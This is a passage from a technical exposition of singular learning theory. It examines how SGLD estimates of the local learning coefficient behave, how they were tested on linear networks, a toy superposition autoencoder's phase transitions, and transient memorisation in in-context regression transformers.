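This derivation ignores random fluctuations. Watanabe's proof accounts for them and shows that, with β = 1/log n, the estimator is unbiased in the limit of infinite data. At this β, the average of n L_n(w) also matches the two leading terms of F_n, which is how Lau and colleagues arrive at the formula. The estimator still has a random error, which shrinks only as 1/√(log n).

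With a million samples, β is about 0.072 and nβ about 72,400. A solution with λ = 8 then has an average excess loss of 0.00011. The estimator multiplies this excess loss by nβ, so an error of 0.0001 in the average loss changes the estimate by about 7.

### Sampling near one solution

The average should cover only the neighbourhood of w*. Lau and colleagues avoid a hard boundary, which is difficult to sample within, and add a pull back towards w*. The density becomes proportional to

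exp( −nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖² ),

where γ is the localisation strength. They conjecture, but have not proved, that for suitable γ this gives the same coefficient as a sharp boundary would.

To draw samples from this density, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. It resembles ordinary training with added noise:

1. Start at w = w*.
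2. Draw a random batch of examples. Compute the loss on the batch and its gradient g, and record the loss.
3. Replace w by w − (ε/2)[nβ g + γ(w − w*)] + noise. Here ε is the step size, and the noise is an independent Gaussian number with variance ε for each weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually thousands of times.
5. Discard the early part of the record, average the rest, subtract L_n(w*) and multiply by nβ.

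With exact gradients and infinitely small steps, the point would in the long run spend time in each region in proportion to the density. Finite steps introduce an error, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) warns that the estimate is probably biased by an amount that depends on ε, however long the run. Each draw takes about as much computation as one training step, so the method works for large networks.

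### What the estimator returns for a quadratic loss

If the loss is exactly quadratic around w*, one can calculate what a perfect sampler would return. Take a single direction u with curvature μ, so that the excess loss is ½μu². The density is then Gaussian with variance 1/(nβμ + γ), and the average excess loss is μ / (2(nβμ + γ)). Multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives the estimate. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* writes it with τ = nβ and r² = 1/γ, where r is the distance a weight would typically wander if only the pull held it back:

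λ̂ = ½ Σ τr²μ / (1 + τr²μ).

Suppose three directions have curvatures 100, 1 and 0.01, and τr² = 1. The three fractions are 0.990, 0.500 and 0.010, so the estimate is 0.75. The true coefficient is 1.5, because all three directions are curved. At τr² = 10,000 the estimate rises to 1.495. The estimate is roughly half the number of directions whose curvature is above 1/(τr²), and it reaches the true coefficient only as τr² goes to infinity.

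The estimate therefore depends on the units of the weights, although λ itself does not. If a change of units multiplies a weight's value by 10, the curvature in that direction falls by a factor of 100. At τr² = 1, a direction of curvature 1 would then contribute 0.005 instead of 0.25. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested this on small ReLU networks. They rescaled two adjacent layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, without changing the network's function, and the estimate stayed constant. But they had set a separate step size for each layer by hand to compensate for the rescaling, and in an ordinary network nobody knows the right compensation in advance.

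The estimator also reflects higher-order terms in the loss that curvature doesn't capture. For a single weight with K = w⁴, the quadratic formula gives zero, but a perfect sampler with nβ = 72,400 and γ = 1 would return almost exactly the correct value, 1/4.

### The settings, and how a bad choice shows itself

In theory, the recommended inverse temperature β is 1/log n, but the estimate depends on n and β only through their product, so in practice users choose a single value for nβ. A larger nβ makes the estimate sensitive to shallower directions, but it also magnifies errors in the average loss and requires smaller steps.

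If the localisation strength γ is too large, the pull towards w* outweighs the gradient, and the estimate drops towards zero whatever the shape of the loss. If γ is too small, the sampling chain can move into a region with lower loss than w*, and the estimate may be negative. For runs that go wrong, Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10, reducing the step size and lengthening the chain. Even common settings can let the weights move too far. In a billion-parameter language model, SGLD chains with such settings moved them enough to change the model's predictions.

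Lau and colleagues call the step size ε the most important setting, and the quadratic case shows why. In a direction with curvature μ, each step multiplies the displacement from w* by 1 − ε(nβμ + γ)/2 before adding noise. If ε(nβμ + γ) exceeds 4, this factor is below −1 and the displacement grows until the numbers overflow. Because every direction uses the same step size, the steepest one limits how large it can be. Shallow directions determine the length of the run, since a direction needs about 1/(ε(nβμ + γ)) steps to reach its full spread.

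Steps that are too large cause spikes in the recorded loss, overestimates and finally overflow. If the steps are too small or too few, the loss is still climbing when the run ends, and the estimate is too low. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope can hide a serious underestimate. They also suggest computing the probability with which an exact sampler would accept each step, and tuning ε until the average is between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower value means that the steps are too large. (Both their guide and Furman and Lau's advise increasing the step size in that case, which contradicts their own explanation and is presumably a slip.)

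Running more chains reduces the noise, and disagreement between them is a sign of instability. More chains don't correct for short runs, because every chain starts at w* and so errs in the same direction. In 2026, William Snell and colleagues released version 2.0 of DevInterp, an open-source package for this kind of sampling.

The effect of γ depends on the step size and the number of steps. For their largest linear networks, Lau and colleagues used γ = 1, a step size of 2×10⁻⁸, 50,000 steps and a million examples. In a completely flat direction, a weight would move about 0.03 in that time, whereas γ's pull alone would let it move about 1. So the chain stayed near w* because the run was short, and γ hardly mattered. In the quadratic model, the run would also have been too short for directions with curvature below about 0.01 to reach their full spread.

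### Tests on linear networks

The first version of Lau and colleagues' paper, from 2023, checked the estimator against exact values only for toy models with two weights. Furman and Lau then ran a larger test on deep linear networks. They generated networks with random depths and widths, reduced the rank of about half the weight matrices, and compared the estimate at each resulting solution with Aoyagi's exact coefficient. The published version of the earlier paper also includes this test.

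| Approximate number of weights | Step size | Sampling steps | Examples | Networks reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1×10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 54 |

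The estimates follow the exact values closely at every size, including when SGD, rather than the researchers, supplied the solution. Furman and Lau plot the relative errors but state no average. Some chains overflowed and gave no estimate, but the number of runs also depended on the available computing power, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the 54 networks in the last row. The researchers tuned the step size once for each row, and a minority of networks had low acceptance values, a sign that the step was too large for them.

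Furman and Lau acknowledge a weakness in the comparison, which is that Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC among all exact solutions, while they measured at a random one. For two 4×4 matrices and a target of zero, the LLC is 8 at some solutions and 6 at others. An estimator that gave too low a value where the LLC is 8 could therefore match the formula and look accurate.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this weakness by constructing solutions whose own LLC they could calculate. Some were the most degenerate solutions of their network, and these were tested in networks with up to 100 million weights. Others were more typical, but calculating their exact LLC requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which limited the networks to about 10,000 weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers, running each for 50,000 steps.

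Plain SGLD did worse in this test than the earlier results suggest. Its estimates were accurate at typical solutions but too low at the most degenerate ones, which matter most to the theory. Larger steps mainly caused more failures. In networks with about 10 million weights, its average error was close to zero only at step sizes where a significant fraction of the runs diverged. Averaging over only the runs that didn't diverge can therefore make the method look better than it is.

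A variant called RMSProp-SGLD did better in the large networks. It divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, so steps are shorter in steep directions and longer in shallow ones. This reduces the conflict over a single step size, and the variant gave good estimates over a wider range of settings. Its errors are also easier to notice, because when the steps are too large it returns estimates far above the theoretical maximum of d/2, or no number at all. However, it overestimates the LLC at typical solutions, which Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain. In the small networks, two samplers that use momentum did best across both kinds of solution.

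No theorem explains why these samplers work. Existing proofs that SGLD converges require, roughly, that the gradient grow no faster than linearly with distance. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than that. The version of the algorithm that uses full gradients has been proved to diverge under such growth. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the samplers' local success an open theoretical problem, and they think explaining it will depend on understanding which region a chain effectively explores.

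### Networks whose true coefficient is unknown

For deep nonlinear networks, no exact values of the learning coefficient are available to compare estimates with, so the available checks are indirect. Furman and Lau say that exact values will remain unavailable until mathematicians make substantial progress.

One way to check the estimate is to compare stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) with a slower sampler that uses the whole data set at every step and corrects for numerical errors. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, Furman and Lau found that the two samplers' estimates agreed for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples, so using batches evidently added little error there. But both samplers used the same starting point and step size, so they could share an error from runs that were too short.

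A more demanding check tests a prediction made in advance. Entropy-SGD is a training method designed to find regions with low free energy, so its solutions should have lower coefficients than those of ordinary SGD. Lau and colleagues trained a network with 1.9 million weights to recognise handwritten digits, 80 times with each method, and the estimates were lower for Entropy-SGD, as predicted.

Both sets of estimates were around 1,000, which the researchers describe as a tiny fraction of the number of weights. The estimates are a doubtful measure of how degenerate the network is, because the settings could leave many directions out of the count. With γ = 100 and 60,000 examples, the quadratic formula gives less than half the full weight to any direction with curvature below about 0.02.

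Lau and colleagues also trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 dataset of small photographs. They varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum one at a time, with five repetitions of each setting. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates of the learning coefficient and higher test accuracy. Training loss reached zero in most runs, so they could not have used it to distinguish those solutions. They used the same sampler settings within each comparison and removed the rare negative or divergent estimates by hand.

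For language, they trained a two-layer transformer with 3.4 million weights ten times from different starting points. The estimates were stable across the runs, which shows that the measurement is repeatable but not that it is unbiased. They set β to 1/log 100, the value the theorem would give for a data set of only 100 examples.

Because the true values are unknown, Lau and colleagues compare networks that differ in one respect. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested whether samplers at least ranked linear networks correctly. The RMSProp variant again did so over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD. They also used the refined LLC to measure single attention heads in a four-layer transformer, where the RMSProp variant gave consistent curves over training and SGLD did not. SGLD could also return plausible but wrong values with no warning sign.

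Even with a perfect sampler, the estimates can rank two solutions in the wrong order. A solution with three directions of curvature 0.01 has a true coefficient of 1.5, and one with two directions of curvature 100 has a true coefficient of 1, but at τr² = 1 their estimates are 0.015 and 0.99. A fair comparison requires identical settings, but these are not sufficient if the curvatures differ greatly.

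### Estimates during training

In the middle of training, a network is usually not at a local minimum. If the chain reaches lower losses nearby, the estimate falls and may become negative, even when w* is very close to a minimum. For example, with one weight, curvature 1, nβ = 72,400 and γ = 1, the estimate becomes negative once w* is about 0.004 away from the minimum, where the loss is only 0.000007 above its minimum value.

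Furman and Lau avoid the problem by replacing the correct answers in the data with the network's own current outputs. The current weights then fit the data perfectly, so they are a global minimum. They applied this to deep linear networks with five inputs and five outputs, trained from small starting weights on a target with singular values 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The loss fell in steps as the network learned one mode after another, and the estimated LLC rose at each step. This agrees with the exact results, because each checkpoint is its own target and the rank of that target rises. In linear networks the steps are already visible in the loss, so the experiment tests the estimator but shows nothing new about training.

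Replacing the answers also makes the estimate describe how many nearby parameter settings compute nearly the same function as the current network, rather than how many do nearly as well on the real task.

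## A small autoencoder that learns in stages

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) studies a nonlinear network with only 18 parameters. Its important critical points are regular polygons. The researchers could calculate exact learning coefficients for some of these polygons, sample the whole Bayesian posterior, and compare it with what SGD does.

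### Six features in two dimensions

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced this one in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) to study superposition, their term for a network storing more features than it has neurons. The usual explanation for why this is possible, which *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) repeats for a nearly identical model, is that inputs are typically sparse. Each contains only a few of the possible features, so features that share neurons rarely interfere with each other.

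Chen and colleagues use six features and two hidden units. The network computes

ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W is a 2×6 matrix and b is a list of six biases. Each input x has exactly one nonzero entry, at a random position, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared difference between input and output, summed over the six entries and averaged over inputs.

Each feature has its own column of W, which is an arrow in the plane. When feature j has the value μ, output i is ReLU(μ Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bᵢ). Ideally, output j is μ and the other five outputs are zero. The dot product of two arrows is zero at a right angle and negative beyond it, and the ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. So with zero biases, two features do not interfere if their arrows are at least 90 degrees apart. Four arrows of length 1, each at a right angle to the next, then reproduce four features perfectly.

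A fifth arrow must be less than 90 degrees from another. Negative biases can cancel weak interference, and longer arrows make up for what the biases subtract from the correct output. In the hexagon, every arrow has length 1.32 and every bias is −0.62. A feature with value 1 then comes out as 1.13, its two neighbours wrongly come out as 0.25, and the other three stay at zero. A feature with a value below 0.35 comes out as zero.

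The polygons are regular because the features are interchangeable. With equal spacing, the pushes from an arrow's neighbours on either side cancel, which leaves two equations in two unknowns, the common length and the common bias. Chen and colleagues found solutions for polygons with five to eight corners. They also checked every number of corners from 9 to 203 that is not a multiple of four and found no solutions.

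A polygon with fewer than six corners leaves some features out. The bias of such a feature is either negative, which makes its output always zero, or equal to the feature's average value, 1/12, which the network then outputs for every input. A corner of a square can also be dead, with a negative bias large enough to keep its output always at zero. Combining these options gives the 18 families of critical points in the paper's catalogue, which may not be complete.

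*Toy Models of Superposition* describes such shapes as seeming "too elegant to be true" and suggests that they may be partly specific to the toy model. But the mechanism is clear, which is why *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses the same network to test a method for breaking networks into parts. A column of W matters only when its feature is present.

### The polygons' losses and learning coefficients

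Each feature that the autoencoder always outputs as zero adds 1/18, or about 0.056, to the loss. The plain square leaves out two features, so its loss is 0.111. Each positive bias lowers the loss by 0.007.

| Configuration | Loss | Exact λ | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, one dead corner, two positive biases | 0.153 | unknown | 4.1 |
| Square, one positive bias | 0.104 | unknown | 5.8 |
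| Pentagon | 0.069 | 7 | 7.7 |
| Pentagon, one positive bias | 0.062 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| Hexagon | 0.048 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

The exact values of λ come from counting the directions that change the loss. Rotating all the arrows together never changes it. At the hexagon, this is the only direction with no effect, which leaves 17 that change the loss, so λ = 17/2. At the plain pentagon, small changes to the sixth arrow and its negative bias also have no effect. This removes three more directions from the count, so λ = 14/2. If the sixth bias is positive, those three directions do change the loss, because the bias has to be exactly 1/12 and the sixth arrow has to have length zero.

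Counting doesn't work for the squares because two arrows at a right angle are just at the point where interference begins, so the loss has different second derivatives on different sides and is not analytic. For a version with four features, Chen and colleagues get 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5, depending on which side they approach the square from. For six features, they have only SGLD estimates. Where exact values exist, the estimates are 0.5 to 1.4 too high.

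### The posterior switches from pentagon to hexagon

The pentagon's loss is higher than the hexagon's by 0.02055, and its coefficient is lower by 1.5. The two leading terms of the free energy formula put the switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 445 samples. Chen and colleagues also add a constant for the prior, a normal distribution that gives less probability to large weights. The hexagon has larger weights, so its constant is 2.75 higher, which moves the predicted switch to 601 samples. They ignore the rest of the formula's remainder.

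To test the prediction, they drew ten data sets at each sample size and ran six sampling chains on each, from random starting points. They used the No-U-Turn sampler, a standard method feasible for a model this small. Each run gave 3,000 samples, which they sorted by number of corners and number of positive biases. The dominant shape changed from pentagon to hexagon between sample sizes of 600 and 700.

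A version with five features gave a similar result, with the posterior moving from the square to the pentagon. The theory also correctly predicted that a square with a positive bias would never dominate the posterior in this version, even though its loss is lower than the plain square's.

This is good evidence that internal model selection happens in a real, though tiny, network at moderate sample sizes. The unknown lower-order terms, which Murfet had acknowledged as a risk, did not prevent the transition. But both polygons are simple enough that counting their effective parameters (14 and 17) and applying the classical formula would have predicted the same switch, so the experiment does not test the part of the theory that goes beyond counting dimensions.

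The agreement between 601 and "600 to 700" is also less precise than it looks. The prior's constant accounts for about 156 of the 601 samples. The likelihood in the paper has a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, which the loss omits. Including it would raise the prediction to about 1,300, so the match holds only if the sampler also omitted it. At 1,000 samples, the formula gives odds of about 1,700 to one in favor of the hexagon, but a run at that size still contained a separate cluster of pentagons, so the real switch is probably more gradual than predicted.

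The method works only within a certain range of dataset sizes. Below 400 data points, the posterior is so spread out that many posterior samples don't resemble any particular polygon. At 4,000, it is so concentrated that most chains stay in the first shape they reach.

### SGD passes through the same shapes

Chen and colleagues then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, in batches of 20. They started some runs near a square, with a little noise added, and 400 others from samples of the posterior at n = 100. The loss curves had long plateaus at heights that matched the losses of the catalogued critical points.

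About a quarter of the 30 random seeds produced runs that moved from one plateau to another. In the run presented as typical, the network began as a square with one dead corner and two positive biases, became a square with four working corners and one positive bias, and ended as a pentagon. The loss fell from 0.153 to 0.104 to 0.069, and the estimated coefficient rose at each drop. Across all the runs there were eight different transitions, and each lowered the loss and raised the estimated coefficient.

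The posterior moves in the same direction as the data set grows, but this doesn't show that one process explains the other. The 18 catalogued critical points form 153 pairs, and by the paper's estimates, the point with the lower loss has the higher λ in all but two. Any method that lowers the loss would therefore almost always move to a higher λ, whether or not λ influenced it. In linear networks, too, SGD and the posterior acquire the modes in the same order without λ needing to affect training.

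### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues propose that transitions in training have "Bayesian antecedents". If SGD moves from configuration A to B, there should be some sample size at which the posterior begins to put more mass on B than on A. They do not claim the reverse, because a posterior transition may connect regions that SGD cannot move between.

The hypothesis makes two testable predictions. First, if one ignores the constant terms, SGD should never move from a solution A to a solution B with both a lower loss and a lower λ, because B would then have the lower free energy at every sample size and the posterior would never switch between them. Second, if a run's transitions come in the same order as their Bayesian counterparts, each should reduce the loss by less per unit increase in λ than the one before. Neither prediction failed. For six of the eight transitions,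 the calculated free energies cross at a plausible sample size. For the other two, the crossing would come at so few samples that small errors in λ or the constants determine whether it exists, and Chen and colleagues call the analysis inconclusive.

Most of these antecedents come from calculations. For instance, the crossing between the square with one positive bias and the pentagon should come at about 380 samples, where the sampler's results are hard to interpret. The clearest transition in the sampled posterior of the six-feature network is from pentagon to hexagon, but SGD never made that transition.

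This is because the loss at the pentagon with a positive sixth bias curves upward in every direction except rotation, so no downhill path leads out. At the plain pentagon, small changes to the sixth feature don't change the loss, so the gradient doesn't push it towards becoming a corner. Chen and colleagues say the transition may still happen, with a low probability at each step.

The two kinds of transition are also mismatched, because the posterior changes as the number of samples grows, while a training run uses the same samples throughout. With the 1,000 examples in these runs, moving from the plain pentagon to the one with a positive bias raises the free energy by about 3.4, which means odds of about 30 to one against the move. The sampled posterior at that size also contained more plain pentagons, yet SGD made the move. SGD's move is still consistent with the hypothesis because the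 two free energies cross later, at about 1,600 samples, although by then the hexagon has nearly all the posterior mass. So even if the hypothesis is true, it does not imply that SGD moves towards whatever the posterior favours given the actual data.

### Does SGD sample from the posterior?

A stronger claim would be that SGD finds each solution with roughly its posterior probability. Theorists have proved versions of this under restrictive conditions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Stephan Mandt, Matthew Hoffman and David Blei, 2017) analyses SGD with a constant step size, which first approaches an optimum and then bounces around it. With the right settings, the points it visits while bouncing are distributed approximately like a posterior. The analysis assumes that the loss is quadratic near the optimum, which is false for singular models.

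Samuel Smith and Quoc Le give another condition in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017). SGD would behave like Langevin sampling, the method behind SGLD, if the noise in its gradients were the same at every setting of the weights and equally strong in every direction. The noise from random batches depends on the weights and the data, so there is no reason to expect either property.

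In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues took an empirical approach, counting the functions that trained networks learned. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images. They trained it a million times from random starting weights, stopping each run as soon as the network made no errors on the training images, and recorded how it then labelled 100 test images. Two networks count as computing the same function if they give all 100 test images the same labels, so there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions.

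To estimate the Bayesian posterior, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, which gives the exact posterior for an infinitely wide network and a good approximation for a wide one. The SGD and posterior samples had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7 per cent of the SGD sample and 99.96 per cent of the posterior sample. The probabilities of these functions under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten, and a few tens of functions accounted for 90 per cent of the total in each sample.

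The correlation also held for clothing images, film reviews and radar data, and for several variants of SGD. Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser". Their explanation is that different functions occupy volumes of weight space that differ by many orders of magnitude, so a search that starts at random will usually run into a large one. This doesn't require training to reach equilibrium.

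If that is right, the agreement should weaken when the volumes are less unequal, and it does. When 20 per cent of the training images had random labels, the functions common to both samples still covered 99.3 per cent of the posterior but only 24.3 per cent of what training found. The trained networks misclassified 13.4 per cent of test images, compared with 5.8 per cent for the Bayesian sample. Training settings matter even with clean labels. With the optimiser Adam, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the test error from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent, and then quadrupling the learning rate lowered it to 2.14 per cent.

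This is impressive evidence for part of what singular learning theory needs. All the functions in the comparison classify the training data perfectly, so it shows that, among solutions that fit, SGD tends to find those that occupy large regions of weight space. It does not test a trade-off between loss and complexity, as in the choice between pentagon and hexagon. It also compares the networks' predictions on 100 images, which do not show which region of weight space produced them.

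### Late training as diffusion through a porous medium

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) try to derive how SGD departs from the posterior. They model late training, when the weights wander near critical points. In ordinary diffusion, the distance from the start grows as the square root of time. A network's weights often move more slowly than that at this stage, as particles do in porous rock, where narrow passages and dead ends delay them. In the model, the low-loss settings of the weights correspond to the pores.

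The model needs two exponents. The LLC λ describes how much low-loss volume there is. The spectral dimension d_s describes how much of it SGD can reach, since the volume visited by time t grows like t^(d_s/2). A relation from the physics of porous media then gives a distance that grows like t^(d_s/2λ). If λ = 40 and d_s = 20, this is t^(1/4), and the weights need 16 times as long to get twice as far. The effective diffusion rate, averaged over a length scale ξ, is

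D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s).

If λ is roughly constant in a region and SGD has reached a steady state there, the probability density of SGD at w is proportional to exp(−L_m(w)/D), with a friction constant set to one. Here L_m is the average loss on m examples. The Bayesian likelihood is exp(−m L_m(w)), which is the same expression raised to the power mD. Apart from the prior, SGD's distribution is therefore a tempered version of the posterior, with a temperature that depends on how easily SGD can move around in the region.

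The derivation assumes large batches, a small learning rate, closeness to a critical point, and a diffusion rate that a single number can describe. It also assumes a steady state exists, which Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge is not guaranteed. It does not cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which most developers use for language models. The result holds within a region of constant λ, so it does not directly explain why SGD ends up in one region rather than another with a different λ.

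In one test, they measured how far the weights moved in three small language models and three image classifiers. A power law explained at least 98 per cent of the variance in the distances. The results also matched the theory's prediction that d_s is never larger than λ. But they calculate d_s by multiplying the measured exponent by 2λ, so the prediction holds exactly when the exponent is at most one half, whatever the value of λ. The test therefore shows only that the weights move no faster than in ordinary diffusion. For one image classifier the exponent is 0.004, so a thousand times as many steps would increase the distance by about 3 per cent. A more relevant finding is that the average LLC and the total distance moved were strongly correlated across networks trained on handwritten digits.

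In another test, they trained many copies of a small network on a toy classification task, used SGLD to approximate the posterior, and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. After they applied the correction with ξ = 0.5, the two distributions nearly coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009 (zero would be a perfect match). However, they chose ξ by checking which values made the theoretical and observed distributions agree, so the match is partly a result of fitting. The choice matters a great deal because, in the formula, a higher λ slows diffusion when ξ is above 1 and speeds it up when ξ is below 1. A convincing test would fit ξ on one set of networks and use it to predict how the solutions of another set are distributed across clusters.

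### Starting points, step sizes and saddles

Plateaus can also be explained without the posterior. As in linear networks, training slows near a critical point, and the path it takes next depends on where it approached the point and which directions lead downhill. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Without the ReLU, and with features of unequal importance, the autoencoder's task reduces to finding the directions in which the data vary most, and the critical points are one global minimum and a series of saddles. Chen and colleagues cite similar results for a class of nonlinear models, and they accept that there is "no necessary relation" between transitions in training and transitions in the posterior.

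The same autoencoder provides the best evidence that starting points and step sizes can decide the outcome. In *toy models of superposition 2*, Neubauer and Assis reproduced the experiments and extended them to less sparse data. Because their features are either 0 or 1, a hexagon with arrows of length √2 and biases of −1 reproduces every input exactly when one feature is active at a time, so no solution has a lower loss.

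At each level of sparsity, they trained 200 networks from noisy squares and 200 from this hexagon, for 20,000 passes through the data. On the sparsest data the hexagon is the best solution, but runs that started from squares seldom found it. Many ended with one or more dead features, and some were still squares. A feature that began with a short arrow and a large negative bias usually stayed dead. In a few additional runs, a step size of 0.05 instead of 0.005 led to the hexagon more often, although the step size does not appear in the posterior.

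This was an informal project, and the result on step size rests on only a few runs. Neubauer and Assis also computed each gradient on all 1,024 training examples, so there was no batch noise, which might have helped some stuck runs escape. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a trained network is a typical sample from the posterior.

They are easier to reconcile with the idea that geometry affects training in some other way. A dead feature's weights can change without changing the loss, which lowers the learning coefficient. Hennick and De Baerdemacker's model predicts that large flat regions hold SGD back. A low coefficient in this autoencoder may therefore partly indicate where training gets stuck, which is not the same as where the posterior has most of its mass.

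## In-context regression: two solutions in competition

In-context learning is a network's ability to pick up a new pattern from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Language models do this with text. In a simpler version, the examples are lists of numbers and the pattern is a hidden linear rule. Of the two good solutions known for this version, one is more accurate on the training data and the other seems to be simpler, which is the kind of tradeoff that the free energy formula describes.

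### The task and its two solutions

The hidden rule t is a list of eight numbers. A training sequence has 16 pairs, each with an input x and an answer y. Each input is a list of eight random numbers, and its answer is the dot product of t and x plus random noise with variance 0.125. The transformer predicts each answer from its input and the pairs before it. The loss is the squared error, averaged over the 16 predictions.

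Before training, the researchers draw M rules from a normal distribution. Every training sequence then uses one of these M rules, picked at random.

The best estimate of t depends on which rules are possible. If t can be any rule from the normal distribution, the best method is ridge regression:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY.

Here X holds the earlier inputs as rows, Y holds their answers, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. This is ordinary least squares with the coefficients shrunk slightly towards zero, and it works for rules that never occurred in training.

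If t must be one of the M training rules, the best estimate is a weighted average of them:

t̂ = Σ pₘ tₘ, with pₘ proportional to exp(−Σ (yⱼ − tₘ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

The inner sum runs over the earlier examples, so a rule that fits them badly gets almost no weight. Researchers call this estimator dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error. A network has to memorise the rules to use it.

Suppose that each rule is a single number, that the training rules are 2 and −1, and that the first example is x = 1, y = 1.5. The memorising estimator gives 2.00, because 2 fits the example far better than −1. Ridge regression gives 1.5/1.125 = 1.33. The memorising estimator is immediately right if the true rule is 2, but if the true rule is 1.5, it stays wrong however many examples follow, while ridge regression approaches 1.5.

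The memorising estimator has the lowest possible expected loss on the training data for every finite M. Its advantage over ridge regression is largest early in a sequence. After four examples, ridge regression has no information about four of the eight directions, and its expected squared error is above 4. With 16 training rules, the memorising estimator can nearly always identify the right one from those four examples.

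### Memorising, generalising, or one after the other

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights on 24 versions of this task. M ranged from 1 to 32,768, and in one further version every sequence had a new rule. All runs started from the same weights and lasted 150,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences per step.

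They compared each network's predictions with those of the two formulas on sequences from the training distribution. They also measured the loss on sequences with new rules, where only ridge regression does well.

| Number of training rules M | Course of training |
|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Goes to the memorising solution, with a slight detour at 6 and 8 |
| 16 to 128 | Approaches ridge regression, then moves to the memorising solution |
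| 182 and 256 | Ends between the two |
| 362 and above | Goes to ridge regression and stays there |

In the second group, the loss on new rules falls towards that of ridge regression and then rises again. Panwar and colleagues had already reported this, and Carroll and colleagues call it "transient ridge". The rise begins later as M grows, after about 2,600 steps for 16 rules, 9,200 for 64 and 14,700 for 128.

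To follow the change in more detail, Carroll and colleagues recorded every network's predictions on 512 fixed sequences throughout training, then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these predictions varied most. The analysis doesn't use the formula for either solution, yet the second direction roughly separates the two. With few rules, the networks' paths run straight to the memorising solution, and as M grows they bend further towards ridge regression. These plots need careful interpretation, because principal component analysis also produces smooth bends from a random walk, and the first two directions account for only 27.5 per cent of the variation. Carroll and colleagues trust the bends because these coincide with the turning points in the loss on new rules.

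### The account by internal model selection

Carroll and colleagues explain the three outcomes with the log-odds formula for two regions of weight space. The memorising solution always has the lower loss, but it has to store more as M grows, so its local learning coefficient (LLC) should rise. The LLC of ridge regression doesn't depend on the list of rules.

With few rules, the memorising solution should be more accurate and simpler, so ridge regression has no advantage at any stage of training. With an intermediate number of rules, the memorising solution is more accurate but more complex. The model should then favour ridge regression early in training and switch to memorising once ridge regression's accumulated excess loss outweighs its advantage in complexity. With many rules, the loss gap is smaller and the complexity gap larger, so training should end before the switch happens.

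They tested this by estimating the LLC of fully trained networks, using those with small M for the memorising solution and those with large M for ridge regression. The LLC of the memorising solution rose with M, as expected, and passed that of ridge regression at about the values of M where the detour begins. But it stopped rising above 32 rules, which Carroll and colleagues call surprising. They suggest that the networks may only partly implement the memorising estimator.

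The estimates are rough. The sampling chains had not fully settled for the final networks with few rules, which represent the memorising solution. The researchers also used nβ = 30, whereas the theorem's value for all 153.6 million training sequences would be about 8 million.

### What the account predicts

Much of this is explanation after the fact, since the detour was known before anyone measured an LLC. But the crossing of the two LLCs near the start of the detour did test the account, which could not have explained the detour if the memorising solution had been simpler than ridge regression at M = 64. The order of the two solutions also follows from the measured loss and LLC, without any fitted constant.

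The formula does not explain the upper boundary. It implies that every network should eventually memorise its rules, but those with 362 or more rules never did. A rough calculation shows the size of the discrepancy. For the fifth to eighth predictions in a sequence, ridge regression lacks information about four, three, two and one of the eight directions respectively, while the memorising estimator has usually identified the rule, even among 362. These four predictions alone make the memorising estimator's average loss about 0.6 lower. In the log-likelihood units that the theorem requires, the difference is about 38 per sequence, or nearly 6 billion over all of training. The opposing complexity term is at most 1.3 million times 18.9, or 25 million, because an LLC cannot exceed half the number of weights.

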